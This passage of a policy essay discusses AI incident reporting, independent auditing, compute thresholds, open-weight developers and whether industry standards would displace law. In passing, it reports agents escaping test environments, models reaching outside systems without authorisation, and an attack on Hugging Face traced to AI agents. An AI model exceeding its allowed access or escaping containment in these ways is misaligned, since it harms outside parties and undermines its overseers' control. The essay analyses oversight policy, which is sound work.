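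The equivalent in AI would be for every company to learn how a rival's agents got out of a test environment before its own agents did the same. Anthropic has reported four cases in which models in evaluation environments reached outside systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in testing. Each company published its account on its own schedule. SAFA's planned reporting rules would at least put the accounts in a common form, so that readers could tell whether companies report different numbers of incidents because their models behave differently or because they define incidents differently.

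A narrow definition of an incident can leave out the most useful cases. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its loss-of-control category covers only incidents in which someone was killed or hurt. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it might not have counted in that category, although a separate one for models that deceive their developers could have applied. A shared rule should cover near misses like the one at Davis-Besse, including attempts that a safeguard stopped.

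Companies will report less if every report leads to a lawsuit or news coverage. Aviation deals with this by requiring airlines to notify the authorities of accidents, while letting pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to a programme that NASA has run since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. AI companies could likewise give public notice of serious incidents, as Amodei proposes, and report near misses confidentially. Embedded evaluators would make the confidential reports more trustworthy, because they could check them against the company's internal logs.

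Reports also have to reach other companies quickly. OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so a reporting period that began only once the company had identified the cause would have started after the danger had passed. If the period begins when someone first notices unexplained activity, other companies can check their own test environments the same day, though there will be some false alarms.

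### Companies grading themselves

Many critics object to letting the industry judge its own products. Stan notes that in September Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticized it. Amodei himself thinks nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The objection applies most strongly to the Accord, under which a company writes the standard, hires the auditor and receives the report.

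Its defenders can reply that the people who understand frontier models mostly work at frontier companies, and that a government without them would write bad tests. This is a good reason to let company engineers advise, but it doesn't require a company to choose or pay its own examiner. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested an alternative for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally picked and paid its auditor. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and SAFA or an agency could assign the testers.

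Anthropic requires that its evaluators own no stake in the company and not depend on it financially, but the company still selects them. Hot Air argues that no auditor from the safety field could be independent, because the field is so closely tied to Anthropic through shared funders and personal connections. Much of its case relies on these associations rather than on examples of evaluators softening or suppressing findings. But it does identify a practical problem, which is that a small field with overlapping funders has few people whom every company and political party would accept. Licensing evaluators from universities, security firms and government laboratories would widen the choice.

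Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that nobody can yet reliably determine what a model might do in future, so even an honest auditor would end up approving dangerous work. If they are right, a better auditor would not help much. A standard can reduce the problem, but not eliminate it, by stating what each test cannot rule out and by treating inconclusive results near the highest thresholds as failures.

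### Barriers for small and open-weight developers

Rules that six large companies can easily afford may keep a seventh out of the market. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA will become an entry requirement and that open-weight developers will have little say in it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want governments to prepare for risks from automated AI research without creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies.

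Hassabis and Amodei both answer that their rules would apply entirely or mainly to frontier companies. Whether this is true depends on where the threshold is set. Hot Air quotes a critic who found that sample legislation from Anthropic defined frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ operations, while the leading models use about 10²⁷. A model trained with a hundredth of the leaders' computing would therefore count as a frontier model. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶.

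The burden would also be uneven. If a full set of tests cost $5 million, it would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. A standard could avoid this by using compute only to select models for a cheap test, and reserving the expensive tests for models that do well on it. The common fund could cover the cheap test for small developers.

Open-weight developers have a harder problem, which subsidies would not solve. Once they publish a model's weights, they cannot meet a safeguard requirement with monitoring and customer checks, as a company that runs its own model can. A neutral standard may therefore block a capable open model while allowing a closed one with the same abilities. This difference in treatment is fair if it reflects a real difference in risk. But companies that sell only closed models profit from it, so they should not decide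 the threshold at which it applies. Hassabis proposes board seats for open-source developers, which would help only if those members could vote on the thresholds.

Zuckerberg goes further and rejects industry-wide coordination, ETV Bharat reports. He thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. That would protect newcomers from incumbents acting together, but companies' thresholds would still differ.

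### Whether a private standard would displace law

An industry body can make a law less likely, because politicians can point to it as proof that somebody is dealing with the problem. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, whereas a shared release standard would assume that companies may build it.

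Supporters of starting with private standards reply that Congress moves more slowly than AI development. Amodei wants companies to set standards alongside legislation, not as a substitute for it. Legislators can also adopt a private standard that has already been tested, as Nevada did with the card industry's rules. Since 2010, state law has required businesses that accept payment cards to follow them.

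The greater danger is a federal law that adopts a weak private standard and forbids anything stronger. According to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the administration's proposed framework would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws. The industry bill that Anthropic's lobbyists promoted in October would also have overridden some state laws. If Congress combined such a clause with SAFA, the companies would still set the rules and states could no longer act.

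In his November essay, Amodei argues that a federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. thezvi, who criticises much of the essay, agrees with both points. Keeping liability would also give companies a reason to go beyond the standard. For example, if a model passed every shared test but the developer's staff had seen it attack real systems, the developer would still have to persuade a court that releasing it was reasonable.
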